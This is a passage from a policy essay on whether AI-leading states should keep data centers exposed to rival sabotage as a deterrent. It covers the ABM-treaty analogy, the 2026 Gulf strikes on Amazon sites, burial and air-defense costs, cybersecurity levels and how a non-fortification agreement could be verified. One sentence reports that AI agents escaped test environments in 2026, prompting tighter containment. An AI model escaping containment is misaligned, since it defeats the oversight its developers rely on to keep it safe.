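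Stronger cybersecurity would take away a rival's option of precise sabotage by hacking and leave the cruder option of missile attack. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which favors deterrence over a race, warns that if AI projects became very resistant to sabotage, deterrence would depend entirely on threats of missile attack and would be dangerously unstable. A leader in AI that fixes its software but leaves its buildings undefended may therefore make the standoff worse.

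A company could reduce the problem by training models on separate campuses. Wildeford and Delaney mention more specialized AI infrastructure as something countries might agree on to support the arrangement. A rival could judge a specialized site's purpose more easily, much as the treaty's location rules made a radar's purpose easier to guess. The rival could also threaten the site without threatening the public. But the site would be a weaker hostage, since its owner would lose less if the rival destroyed it.

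#### Military AI that retaliation depends on

The Modern War Institute at West Point says AI may become part of the systems that governments use to detect a nuclear attack and order a response. The American version has an estimated 250 or more separate systems on the ground, in space, in the air and under the sea. In March 2025 the general in charge of American nuclear forces told the Senate that AI would help people understand a situation and decide faster.

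A data center that supports this work is more like a missile than a city, so by Schelling's reasoning its owner should protect it. If China disabled the site while trying to stop a training run, the United States might think a nuclear attack had begun. Both countries are safer if neither can disable the other's sites of this kind. The Modern War Institute also suggests restraint because tampering with a very advanced AI system could disable the safeguards that keep it under human control. It thinks nuclear powers might eventually agree, openly or tacitly, to leave such systems alone.

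Other military AI, such as systems that find submarines or track mobile missile launchers, threatens the rival's second strike, so Schelling's theory gives no reason to want it protected. The same chips could run either kind of AI. Schelling admitted that most weapons fall between his two extremes, and most military data centers probably would too.

An understanding not to fortify data centers would need an exception for sites that support retaliation, and a government could abuse the exception by moving its frontier training into those sites. Limiting the size of protected sites might help, because running a finished model to interpret warning data should take far fewer chips than training a new frontier model. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty similarly limited a defended site to 100 interceptors.

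#### Unequal numbers of sites

Nuclear deterrence can work between very unequal arsenals. In 2016, according to Glaser and Fetter, China had about 45 missiles that could reach American cities, while the Soviet arsenal had once exceeded 10,000 warheads. They still thought the United States should accept being vulnerable to China. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* explains that the imbalance matters little because a president considering a war over Taiwan would have to ask whether it was worth risking, say, half a million American lives. The prospect of ten times as many Chinese deaths would not reduce the American losses.

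This works because a few warheads do so much harm. Glaser and Fetter cite calculations that 40 one-megaton weapons could kill a fifth of the American population, counting the effects of fire. Destroying a data center, by contrast, removes only that site's share of the country's computing power. Suppose the leader has 20 large sites, its rival has 4, and each can disable 5 of the other's. The rival could lose all its large sites, while the leader would keep 15 and might still succeed in a bid. Equal ability to attack would then restrain the weaker country much more than the leader, although the leader's promise is the one in doubt.

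Schelling's arithmetic for missiles makes this worse. He supposed that a country needed 100 surviving missiles to retaliate and that each attacking missile had an even chance of destroying one. To prevent retaliation, an attacker would need just over 200 missiles against a force of 200, more than 800 against 400, and more than 2,400 against 800. He welcomed this result because larger forces on both sides made a disarming strike harder.

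The same calculation for data centers is less reassuring. If a bid needs five surviving sites that can work together, and each act of sabotage has an even chance of disabling one, a rival needs just over 10 attacks against 10 sites, more than 40 against 20, and more than 120 against 40. A leader could therefore escape its exposure by building more data centers, even if all of them were above ground and undefended. Mazarr's remark that there are hundreds of AI-related targets suggests this is a practical problem, though only some would matter for a bid at any given time. An agreement that covered bunkers and air defenses but not the number of sites would not solve it.

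Russia, which has few important data centers, is a more extreme case. Leaving American data centers exposed could still make American promises credible to Russia, because only the country making a promise has to provide a hostage. But the United States also needs to believe that Russia will spare those sites, and Russia has no comparable sites to put at risk in return. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. To deter an attack, American leaders would have to rely on threats of retaliation or on another kind of hostage, such as trade.

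### What carries over from the treaty

The treaty's most useful lesson for AI is that a defensive measure can threaten a rival. Hardening a data center does this only if the work inside could let the owner attack without consequences. The lesson applies more directly to the work itself, as the comparison with a missile defense site suggests.

The treaty's method of restricting things visible from above, such as large radars, also carries over to data centers to some extent. Excavation and air defenses can be seen this way, but software security and a decision to let AI systems design their successors cannot.

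Glaser and Fetter describe an episode that shows why an explicit agreement might be worth having even when the exposure already exists. In its 2010 nuclear policy review, the United States did not say clearly whether it accepted its growing vulnerability to Chinese retaliation. Chinese experts distrusted this and asked why Washington could not answer "so simple a question". China's missiles could already reach American cities, but the Chinese could not tell from this whether the United States meant to remain vulnerable. If the same is true of data centers, a government that wants credit for leaving them exposed will have to say that it intends to keep them that way.

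The treaty gives much less support to the idea that exposure can enforce a promise. A Soviet leader in 1975 could rely on his missiles without having to use them first, and if he discovered a new American radar, he had years to respond. A rival that relies on exposed data centers must be ready to attack a country in peacetime, on incomplete evidence, when that country may not have attacked anyone. Leaving data centers open to attack could still be a good idea, but the case for it has to rest on how it changes the leading country's incentives and how the rival would behave.

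## How exposed AI infrastructure is and what protecting it would take

Leaving its data centers exposed makes a leader's promises more credible only if it could protect those data centers, so the proposal depends on practical facts about buildings, chips and hackers. Some of these facts became clearer in 2026, when Iranian attacks damaged several Amazon data centers in the Gulf.

### Where the chips are

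The five largest AI sites that Epoch AI tracks are all American. They are Colossus 2 (1,246 megawatts); a campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon built for Anthropic (1,037); OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas (824); Meta's Prometheus in Ohio (676); and a Microsoft campus in Atlanta (636). Together they have 28 percent of the computing power capacity at all 99 sites. Texas has 15 of the 99, and Ohio and Virginia have seven each.

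No single site has a large share of the total, though. Colossus 2, the largest, has about 8 percent of the capacity that Epoch AI tracks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the database covers 46 percent of the world's AI computing power, with a range of 30 to 79 percent, so Colossus 2 probably has between 2 and 6 percent of the world total. Losing it would severely disrupt one company's training run but would reduce total American capacity much less.

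Individual sites are still growing fast. In August 2024 the largest was a Google campus in Papillion, Nebraska, with the computing power of 80,000 Nvidia H100s, a chip the industry uses as a unit of measure. Colossus 2 has the equivalent of about 1.5 million. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the power capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Epoch AI expects five American sites to exceed 1,500 megawatts by the end of 2028.

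Outsiders know much less about Chinese data centers. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a visualization of Epoch AI's data, notes that only three of the 86 sites then in the database were Chinese, and attributes this to the limits of open sources. One of the best documented is Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that it has a capacity of 170 megawatts, cost $6.4 billion and will grow to 351 megawatts by early 2028. In early November it had about 7 percent of Colossus 2's computing power. Epoch AI relied partly on satellite images of cooling fans and parked cars to work out when its buildings began operating.

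China's sites are also getting bigger. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* describes reports from anonymous sources that DeepSeek plans a site of about one gigawatt in Ulanqab, part of which could open in late 2027 or early 2028. The Chinese government is steering energy-intensive computing toward western regions where electricity is cheaper, so a growing share of its capacity may end up there.

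Every site depends on infrastructure outside its fence. Cooling and other overhead add 20 to 50 percent to the power the computing hardware needs, and a site without power or cooling has to shut down even if its chips are intact. An executive at Khazna, an Emirati company building a giant AI campus in Abu Dhabi, said in Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026) that the campus also relies on power plants, transmission lines and network connections beyond the company's buildings.

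Replacing destroyed chips could take longer than repairing a building. Taiwan is central to making the best ones, and Hendrycks and Khoja think a powerful state could block the supply for months or years. China's own supply is narrow too. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, reported in 2025 that one Chinese manufacturer, SMIC, made all of Huawei's high-volume chips. Huawei is also short of high-bandwidth memory, the very fast memory AI chips need. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

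Hendrycks and colleagues do not want to preserve this weakness. They urge the United States to make AI chips at home, which would help it replace any that a rival destroyed. Threats against American data centers would then be somewhat less effective, even if the buildings were just as open to attack.

### What the strikes in the Gulf did

The United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, and Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces. In early March, Fortune (2026) reported that Iranian drones had hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and that another drone had landed near an Amazon data center in Bahrain. Amazon said the attacks damaged the buildings and disrupted their power, and that water from fire suppression caused more damage (Help Net Security, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*, 2026).

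Cloud companies plan for accidents by dividing each region into *availability zones*, groups of data centers far enough apart that a fire or flood should affect only one. Christian (2026) explains in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* that this safeguard failed because the attacks damaged several sites at once. When a second zone in Bahrain failed in April, Amazon's whole Bahrain region went offline.

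At the end of April, Amazon expected repairs to take several months, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026). In mid-September, the company said it could not recover anything stored only in Bahrain or in one of its three Emirati zones. Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026) reports that Amazon was still working on the other two zones and would say more about Bahrain in early 2027. In late October, more than seven months after the first strikes, EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reported that Amazon had still not restored service in Bahrain and parts of the UAE.

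A company might rebuild faster in peacetime. The fighting continued on and off, and Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* says that cruise missiles later hit the Bahraini data center, which Iranian state media described as destroyed. Amazon may also have seen little point in hurrying to put new equipment in the same place. Still, a few drones and one near miss were enough to start an outage that lasted months.

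Most customers lost little, because they had backups or had already moved their work to other regions. An AI developer with copies of its model weights elsewhere would be in a similar position, but it would have to find a very large number of specialized chips before it could continue training.

The strikes are good evidence that large data centers are fragile but weak evidence that a state would attack one in peacetime to stop an AI project. Iran was responding to airstrikes on its own territory, and the Amazon sites ran ordinary cloud services, including some for banks. Khazna says that all its Emirati data centers kept running, but it sells data center capacity and so has a reason to stress this.

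Iran has since threatened AI sites specifically. In April its armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE, the first part of the Abu Dhabi campus, as a possible target. A map in the video placed the site near an air base used by American troops. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, reports that the site's location was not publicly known and that two people familiar with the matter confirmed the map was right. If Iran could find the site, keeping locations secret would do little to protect against China or the United States.

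The threats have not stopped construction. EnterpriseAM reports that work generally continues on more than $100 billion of major AI projects in the Gulf, despite a sharp rise in insurance costs. But Tom's Hardware, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, says OpenAI had not signed a lease for its share of the Abu Dhabi campus by September.

### Hackers and insiders

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) defines five levels of security by the attackers each should be able to stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 2 professional hackers looking for easy targets, and level 3 criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Level 4 should stop routine operations by the most capable state hackers, and level 5 the operations their governments prioritize most.

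A government that feared a bid for dominance would presumably give top priority to stopping it, so only level 5 would reliably keep that government out. The compromise Barnett and Scher described, which would stop non-state groups but not governments, would be around level 3. But the required level may rise, because Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI to let people without much expertise carry out attacks that now take a state's resources. If they are right, a company will need something closer to level 4 just to keep out criminals, and it will have trouble leaving governments a way in.

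AI companies seem to be well short of level 5. Hendrycks and colleagues think that one undisclosed flaw in a phone or an office messaging app would be enough to spy on most of these companies. They offer no audit to support this, and the standoff they favor depends on weak security, but the companies' own standards also suggest that their protection falls short. In May 2025, Anthropic adopted a stricter standard for protecting its most capable model's weights, but it did not cover state programs that specifically targeted the company. RAND concluded in 2024 that defending against the most capable attackers would take much more investment over several years.

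RAND's levels are about theft, not sabotage. A thief has to get a copy of a very large file out of the building, while a saboteur only has to change something inside. A developer could make theft much harder by limiting how much data can leave its network, but this would not protect a training run or a cooling system. So a company that reached level 5 for its weights might still be open to sabotage, and its rivals would have trouble telling how vulnerable it was.

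Part of this exposure is easy to reduce. Better employee screening and tighter access limits cost money and annoy people, but any large company could start on them immediately. Nobody can reach level 5 quickly, even with an unlimited budget. Hendrycks and Khoja add that defending against every kind of sabotage in the near term would make a company much less competitive. The leading companies have the most reason to delay this work.

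### Burial, air defense and dispersal

Hendrycks and colleagues say that a data center can take three to five times as long to build underground as on the surface, and that building underground could raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. They give no source for either figure, but a comparison with surface construction provides a rough check.

TechSpot, reporting on Epoch AI's map, says that Meta's Prometheus had cost $18 billion and drew about 691 megawatts. Reuters puts the cost of the one-gigawatt Stargate UAE cluster at $30 billion. Together with Horinger, these figures give a range of roughly $26 million to $38 million per megawatt, or about $30 billion for a gigawatt.

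Burial would make the building, power supply and cooling more expensive, but not the chips. If everything except the chips accounts for $10 billion of the $30 billion, and burial makes that part five times as expensive, the site would cost $70 billion. At the same rate, a five-gigawatt site would cost $350 billion. The estimate of several hundred billion is therefore plausible for a site several times larger than any that exists today, but seems too high for one the size of Colossus 2.

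The United States could afford a $70 billion site. Epoch AI estimates that American investment in AI data centers, hardware and networking reached 1.4 percent of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, or over $400 billion a year. The extra $40 billion for burial would equal about a month of that spending.

The delay would be a bigger obstacle, because a company that buried its main training site would probably fall behind before it could use the site. Epoch AI finds that the largest surface sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. Khazna enclosed two 100-megawatt buildings in Abu Dhabi within about 12 months of the project's announcement. If an underground site took three to five times as long as a two-year surface project, it would open in six to ten years. Even if the largest surface sites doubled in size only every two years, much more slowly than they do now, they would be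 eight times as large after six years. Hendrycks and colleagues also think expanding an underground site tenfold after construction would be prohibitively difficult.

Reuters reports that data centers already operate in disused mines, Cold War bunkers and caves in the United States, China and Europe. These sites show that burial works when the space already exists and the computers produce a manageable amount of heat. Chips drawing a gigawatt turn nearly all of that electricity into heat, which has to leave through equipment that reaches the surface. That equipment would still be exposed even if the chips were safe.

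It would be much more practical for a government to bury copies of model weights, which take up little space, along with a modest reserve of chips. UAE officials are considering sites inside mountains for their most sensitive data, including military data. A buried reserve might protect a finished model and enough computers to use it, but it would not protect a frontier training run.

The Emirati government's plans are the best current evidence of how far a state worried about attack will go to protect its data centers. The Abu Dhabi campus was supposed to put five gigawatts on 26 square kilometers. According to Reuters, officials now expect to keep the first gigawatt there and probably spread the rest around the country. They are also considering interceptors, electronic jamming, blast-resistant concrete, and backup power and cooling. Reuters could not determine what this would add to the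 cost or schedule, and G42, the Emirati company leading the project, says work is proceeding as planned. The Emiratis evidently think hardening could help, although they are worried about Iranian weapons, not Chinese or American ones.

Air defense could make drone attacks and some missile attacks much less likely to succeed. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right that above-ground sites cannot be defended against hypersonic missiles, a major power would still have its most destructive option. Air defenses around an American site would therefore mostly protect it from weaker countries and from small attacks that a major power might hope to deny carrying out. China could still stop an American bid for dominance, but only with an attack that looked much more like the start of a war.

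Dispersing data centers forces a rival to hit more sites. But dispersed sites need more high-speed connections and are harder to use as a single supercomputer, according to KultureGeek's *Les Émirats vont disperser et fortifier leur mégaprojet de data centers IA*. How much these drawbacks matter depends on how well developers can train one model across several sites.

### Changes that could end the exposure anyway

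#### Training across several sites

Developers want to train across several sites even without a threat of attack, because few places can supply several gigawatts of power. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* describes training across several buildings and campuses as a growing industry focus. Google already has clusters of campuses around Omaha, Nebraska, and Columbus, Ohio. The Columbus cluster has more than a gigawatt of computing capacity, about half of it for AI.

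China may be trying this over much longer distances. *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a blog post by the data center services company Introl, describes a network that opened in December 2025 and connects 40 cities. Its operators claim 98 percent of the efficiency of a single data center. That would be remarkable for training frontier models, but a secondhand claim on a vendor's blog is not enough to show that it applies to them.

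When a training run is split between distant sites, limited bandwidth is a bigger problem than signal delay. The chips have to exchange a great deal of data at each step, and links between cities carry much less than links within a building. A signal can travel 2,000 kilometers through optical fiber and back in about 20 milliseconds, while one step of a large training run may take seconds. Developers can pay for higher-capacity links. They can also let each site train its own copy of the model for a while and then combine the results, which greatly reduces the traffic but may produce a somewhat worse model.

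If developers solve these problems, a rival that disabled one of five equal sites would slow a training run by about a fifth instead of stopping it.

#### More efficient algorithms

Better algorithms let a developer train an equally capable model with fewer chips. If the computing power needed for a given level of ability halves each year, a training run that fills a 1,000-megawatt site today would need only 125 megawatts in three years. A site that size would be smaller than Horinger and close to 100 megawatts, below which Epoch AI finds sites harder to identify.

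So far companies have used such savings to train better models rather than build smaller sites, and the largest sites keep growing. The effect on the proposal depends on what a bid for dominance takes. A country that has to stay well ahead of its rivals will still need the largest sites, which will still be exposed. But if a fixed level of ability is enough, a site that nobody is watching will eventually be able to reach it.

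#### Spare capacity

Spare capacity is growing as companies build more sites. If Epoch AI's projections are right, the five largest American sites in 2028 will each be bigger than any site today. Any one of them could take over a training run that now needs the largest site in the world. Developers may want to use all five for an even larger run, but a country that lost one could still do larger training runs than anyone could in 2026.

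Not all of the machines are available for other work. Epoch AI says that data centers typically use 60 to 80 percent of their power capacity, and that idle time and maintenance account for the rest. A developer that lost a site would have to move its own work or persuade other customers to give up computing capacity. A government could order companies to free up capacity in an emergency, so a country has more spare capacity than any one of its companies.

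#### Data centers in orbit

Some companies want to put data centers in space, where sunlight is nearly constant and noise doesn't disturb neighbors. In November 2025, Google announced plans for two prototype satellites by early 2027, and the American startup Starcloud launched a satellite with a single Nvidia H100. By comparison, the Colossus 2 data center has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s. Supplying one gigawatt in orbit would take about 2.5 square kilometers of solar panels that convert 30 percent of sunlight into electricity, plus large radiators to get rid of the heat.

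Orbiting data centers would not necessarily be safer. Satellites follow predictable paths, and several countries have weapons that can destroy them. An attack would kill nobody on the ground, but the debris could damage the attacker's own satellites. If a company spread its chips over thousands of satellites, destroying enough of them would be slow and expensive. For now, orbital data centers are too small to affect the argument.

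### Which kinds of exposure are a choice

Whether a government is choosing to stay exposed depends on the kind of attack and on how far ahead it is planning.

| Exposure | What would reduce it | Choice or fact |
|---|---|---|
| Missile attack by a major power on existing sites | Replacing them with underground sites over many years | Fact |
| Missile attack by a major power on future sites | Building underground from the start | Choice, at the cost of years of delay |
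| Drones and other small attacks | Air defense and stronger buildings | Choice |
| Loss of power or cooling | Backup equipment and separate supplies | Partly a choice |
| Interruption of the chip supply | New factories or large stockpiles | Fact for several years |
| Criminal hackers and disloyal employees | Known security measures | Choice |
| Hackers working for a determined major power | Years of investment in security | Fact now, but owners choose how fast to change it |
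| Concentration of training at one site | Fast links between sites | Increasingly a choice |

China would learn little from a promise not to bury data centers at the moment, since burying them would slow American companies down anyway. The promise would mean more if progress in AI slowed, because a site that took eight years to build would no longer be obsolete when it opened.

A promise to keep training concentrated would be worth more, because companies are already learning to spread it out and have good commercial reasons to do so. To some extent, so would a promise to keep cybersecurity weak, because developers want to protect their secrets from competitors and criminals.

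## What an agreement not to fortify would have to say, and how it could be checked

A government that leaves its data centers exposed to reassure a rival needs the rival to agree that it has kept its promise, so the two have to settle what counts as fortification. Hendrycks and Khoja advise only against hardening that others could see as "a drastic escalation", which leaves the definition to the rival. They also defend some vagueness in deterrence. They note that many laws use words like "reasonable", and that no country has taken down the American power grid even though Washington has never specified which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response.

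An agreement not to fortify would need to list what counts as fortification, because vagueness can help a threat but does much less for a promise. A rival that doesn't know where a threat's line is has reason to stay well away from it. But if China decides after the fact what a promise meant, the United States can't count on getting credit for keeping it. A judge can rule on what "reasonable" means in a domestic dispute, but the United States and China have no judge to settle theirs.

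### A draft list

The agreement should ban measures that mainly stop attacks by a major power and allow those that mainly stop weaker attackers. It should cover only large sites, since other countries have little reason to object to a hospital keeping its servers in the basement. One possible cutoff is 100 megawatts, because Epoch AI finds smaller sites harder to identify.

| Measure | What it mainly does | Draft rule |
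|---|---|---|
| Putting a large site underground or underwater | Protects against missiles | Banned |
| Interceptors near a large site that can hit ballistic or hypersonic missiles | Protects against missiles | Banned |
| Large sites that a country has not declared | Lets a bid for dominance survive the loss of the known sites | Banned |
| Fences, guards and employee screening | Stops thieves, terrorists and disloyal staff | Allowed |
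| Guns and jammers against small drones | Stops terrorists and weaker states | Allowed |
| Backup power and cooling | Keeps a site running through storms and accidents | Allowed above ground |
| Copies of model weights kept elsewhere | Protects against fire and extortion | Allowed |
| Stronger cybersecurity | Hinders every attacker to some degree | Disputed |

The ban on burial is the easiest to write. The ban on interceptors is harder because of Golden Dome, Trump's planned national missile shield, which is supposed to stop limited attacks first. A few conventional missiles aimed at a data center would be a limited attack, so the United States could keep every interceptor battery away from its data centers and still protect them with the national shield. To avoid this, it would have to leave places like Memphis and Abilene outside the shield, and a president probably wouldn't want to defend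 that decision to people in Tennessee or Texas. An American promise not to defend data centers against missiles will therefore be hard to believe while Golden Dome continues, unless the shield doesn't work.

Banning undeclared sites would not stop a leader from building more declared ones, so an agreement could also require each country to keep a share of its AI chips, say 80 percent, at a limited number of sites. This requirement would interfere with business far more than a ban on bunkers would.

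Copies of weights are on the allowed list mainly because no inspector could be sure of finding them all. The agreement therefore can't control a model that already exists. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, has a similar limit. They write that governments have to act before anyone trains a dangerous model, because afterward they would need much more intrusive measures to control both its use and the training of its successors.

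The agreement would also cover property that the governments don't own. In 1972 the two superpowers controlled everything that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, cite Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison's observation that governments led the development of nuclear weapons, while private companies are leading that of AI.

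### Security that stops criminals but not governments

Hendrycks and colleagues want data centers to be secure enough to stop terrorists but not a superpower. For physical defenses, this level of security is fairly simple to specify because the attackers' weapons differ so much. For example, a fence that stops a burglar would not stop a missile.

Cyber defenses are harder to sort by the attacker they stop. A criminal and an intelligence service may use the same software flaw, and a company that fixes it stops both from using it. The intelligence service's main advantages are that it knows of more flaws, can recruit the company's employees and can wait longer.

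This does allow rough grading. Suppose a criminal gang knows one way into a company and a major power knows five. An upgrade has a 50 percent chance of closing each one, independently of the others. The gang then still has a way in 50 percent of the time, and the major power has at least one about 97 percent of the time. If a better upgrade has a 90 percent chance of closing each one, the figures fall to 10 percent and about 41 percent.

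In the earlier example of a bid for dominance, the leader kept its promise only if sabotage would succeed more than two-thirds of the time. The weaker upgrade meets that condition if the rival can turn access into successful sabotage, while the stronger one does not. But a company that wants to keep out criminals will prefer the stronger upgrade, because a gang that gets in half the time is still a serious problem.

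The two sides couldn't write an agreement that separates defenses against the rival from defenses against criminals. Nobody can count the flaws that remain in a system, since its owner would fix any it knew about. An agreement might instead prohibit certain practices, such as cutting a training cluster off from outside networks, but these are often the best protection against criminals too. Deliberately building an entrance for the rival would be worse, because anyone else who found it could use it, and the company would have to keep it open even after learning that someone had.

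Demands for security are also growing for reasons unrelated to China. AI agents escaped from test environments in 2026, and developers have since tightened containment, which may also keep rivals out. Loosening it again at a government's request would make accidents more likely.

Classifying security by what it protects seems more promising than classifying it by whom it stops. A company could guard its weights as well as it can against everyone and leave its building, power lines and cooling equipment above ground. The two kinds of protection aren't fully separate, because protecting the weights well also makes the training software harder to corrupt. But an agreement of this kind would not have to limit cybersecurity at all.

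Allowing cybersecurity would take away a rival's option of hacking and make it rely more on missiles, which *Against racing to AGI* describes as dangerously unstable. Cybersecurity probably still has to be allowed, so the agreement needs some other way to stop a project without bombing it.

### What outsiders can see

Satellites can watch for most of what the draft bans. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), using satellite images to detect the construction of data centers, chip factories and power infrastructure is highly feasible within a year. Infrared images can also show whether a site is in use. A working data center's chips run and need cooling around the clock, so its temperature may stay steadier than that of other buildings. Intelligence agencies already use geophysical sensors to look for underground construction.

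Images are much less useful for determining a site's purpose. They are unlikely to show whether a data center is used for AI, and cooling equipment may be the only visible feature that distinguishes a data center from other industrial buildings. This matters less for a ban on fortification than for a ban on certain kinds of AI, because a fortification ban could cover every large data center.

A site's size matters more. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing an international AI agreement and examines how small a site can be before each method stops working. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites can reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts, roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. A 100-megawatt cutoff is well above that.

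Satellites may become less able to find the sites that matter, because better algorithms keep shrinking the site needed for a given level of AI ability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed has fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over two years, work that fills a 100-megawatt site today would fit into one too small for satellites to find reliably.

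Underwater sites are harder to assess, and they would be attractive to a cheater because they would be hard to find and hard to hit. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), data centers that are underwater or otherwise hidden and have strong security would be hard to find with satellite images and similar methods. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines heat, sound and visual surveillance as ways to find underwater sites. When that study began, nobody had seriously investigated whether they could be found, and it was unclear whether anyone could build one large enough to train a frontier model.

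#### Following the chips

A country that wanted a secret duplicate site would also have to fill it with chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think that tracking newly made chips is currently feasible because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that frontier chips need. Only three firms make high-bandwidth memory, and only one makes the most advanced lithography machines. If inspectors followed every new chip from the factory to a declared site, a secret site could use only chips its owner had hidden before the agreement began.

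Many chips are already unaccounted for. Using figures from 2025, Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had located the facilities housing only 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI was looking only for big sites, and its database now covers a larger share. It could trace 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that owned them. About 1.1 million of the rest were in China, and the others belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. Just 100,000 missing chips would be enough for ten sites of the smallest size that satellites can reliably find. Intelligence agencies surely know more than Epoch AI does, but a government that had prepared to cheat would have had years to hide its chips.

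#### What takes an inspector

Inspectors can check things that satellite images don't show, such as the thickness of a roof or whether a building has a second basement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends adapting a practice of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which compares nuclear facilities with their declared designs. In a data center, this could reveal hidden rooms full of chips. Most data centers already have cameras, which could help show that nobody was moving chips elsewhere.

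Fujimoto and Benz describe a narrow inspection used under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads, with very little disruption to the missile bases. Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no equivalent, because experts can't yet examine a model and agree on whether it will do something harmful.

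Verification is a serious problem for treaties about AI, but much less so for a treaty about physical defenses, because any trained inspector can measure the depth of a tunnel or the location of an interceptor battery. This is the best argument for an agreement on fortification over a more ambitious one. Neither satellites nor inspectors can establish how well a company's software would resist a determined government, which is another reason to leave cybersecurity out of the agreement.

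### Seeing the bunker but missing the bid

An agreement not to fortify could be easy to check and still fail to restrain the leader. Even if a rival knows that every data center is above ground, it has to recognize a bid for dominance to know when to attack. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that governments will often fail to recognize one. His essay criticizes a proposal by Hendrycks, who edits the magazine.

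Arnold has four objections. First, computing power, chips and data centers are unreliable measures of progress, because new algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from data matter too. He cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model of January 2025 needed far less infrastructure than American models and surprised officials in Washington. Second, progress may come in bursts that are over before a rival understands them. Third, developers are spread across many companies and sites, at least a dozen of them in the United States. Fourth, spying on a rival's progress is hard to distinguish from stealing its secrets, so monitoring could make relations worse.

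He worries that the United States might see China stockpiling chips, conclude that it was racing for superintelligence, and sabotage what was really a national cloud computing program. He also worries that the United States might miss a new model design and not act until it was too late.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. That seems to be a good defense of their framework, since governments will spy on each other's AI projects and misjudge them whatever anyone recommends. It is a weaker defense of an agreement not to fortify, because a country that has agreed to stay exposed suffers more from a rival's mistake than one that has protected itself. Such a country may reasonably ask how good the rival's information is before it signs.

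The two countries would also have unequal information. Arnold thinks that China can see into American companies more easily than the United States can see into Chinese ones, because Western security is lax and the Chinese government has much more freedom to watch people at home. China's leading companies release many of their models openly, which gives outsiders some information about their progress. But if both countries left their data centers exposed on identical terms, China would probably have a better idea of when to attack. This would help make American promises credible to China but do little to make Chinese promises credible to the United States.

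#### How much openness is safe

More openness would reduce these mistakes, but it has a drawback that the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 is a general obstacle to arms control. The information needed to show that a country is keeping an agreement may also help an enemy attack that country.

Inspections could reveal too much even under an agreement meant to keep an attack possible. The leader wants to be open only to an attack that comes if it makes a bid and that is too serious for the rival to undertake lightly. An inspector who learned which pump or control system could shut down a whole campus would give the rival an easy way to do so at any time, and the damage might look like an ordinary breakdown. Criminals and other countries might get the same information from the rival.

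Disclosing what the outside of a site looks like would do very little harm, because Epoch AI already publishes the locations and approximate capacities of the largest ones. Disclosing details of networks, cooling controls and training methods could do a great deal of harm. Inspectors checking for fortification would need to see foundations, roofs and the surrounding land, but could mostly stay away from the computers. Inspectors checking for a bid would have to get much closer to them. Scher and colleagues, whose treaty relies on such inspectors, list the leaking of sensitive information among its drawbacks.

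### How much time a rival would have

Both sides will also want to know what happens if the leader starts hardening its sites anyway. Suppose that the hardening takes *H* months to complete, the rival notices it after *D* months, and the rival then needs *R* months to confirm what is happening, decide what to do and act. The restraint holds only if

H − D > R

so that the rival can respond while the sites are still exposed. The following figures are only illustrative.

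| | H | D | R | H − D | Does the restraint hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving to a buried site | 72 | 12 | 12 | 60 | Yes, with 48 months to spare |
| Upgrading cybersecurity | 6 | 6 | 3 | 0 | No |

The 72 months for the buried site are at the low end of the six to ten years that burial might take. The rival could fail to notice the digging for almost five years and still have time to respond. The rival learns of the cyber upgrade only when its hackers lose access, and by then the upgrade is complete. Even if the rival noticed the upgrade after three months, it would have no time to spare.

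The rival can't know in advance how long it will take to notice, so it may be more realistic to assume a constant chance of noticing, say 10 percent each month. The rival would then have about a 99.8 percent chance of noticing the buried site within the 60 months available. For the cyber upgrade, it would have only three months and a 27 percent chance. If a secret duplicate site on the surface took 24 months to build and the rival again needed 12 to respond, it would have 12 months to notice and about a 72 percent chance of doing so.

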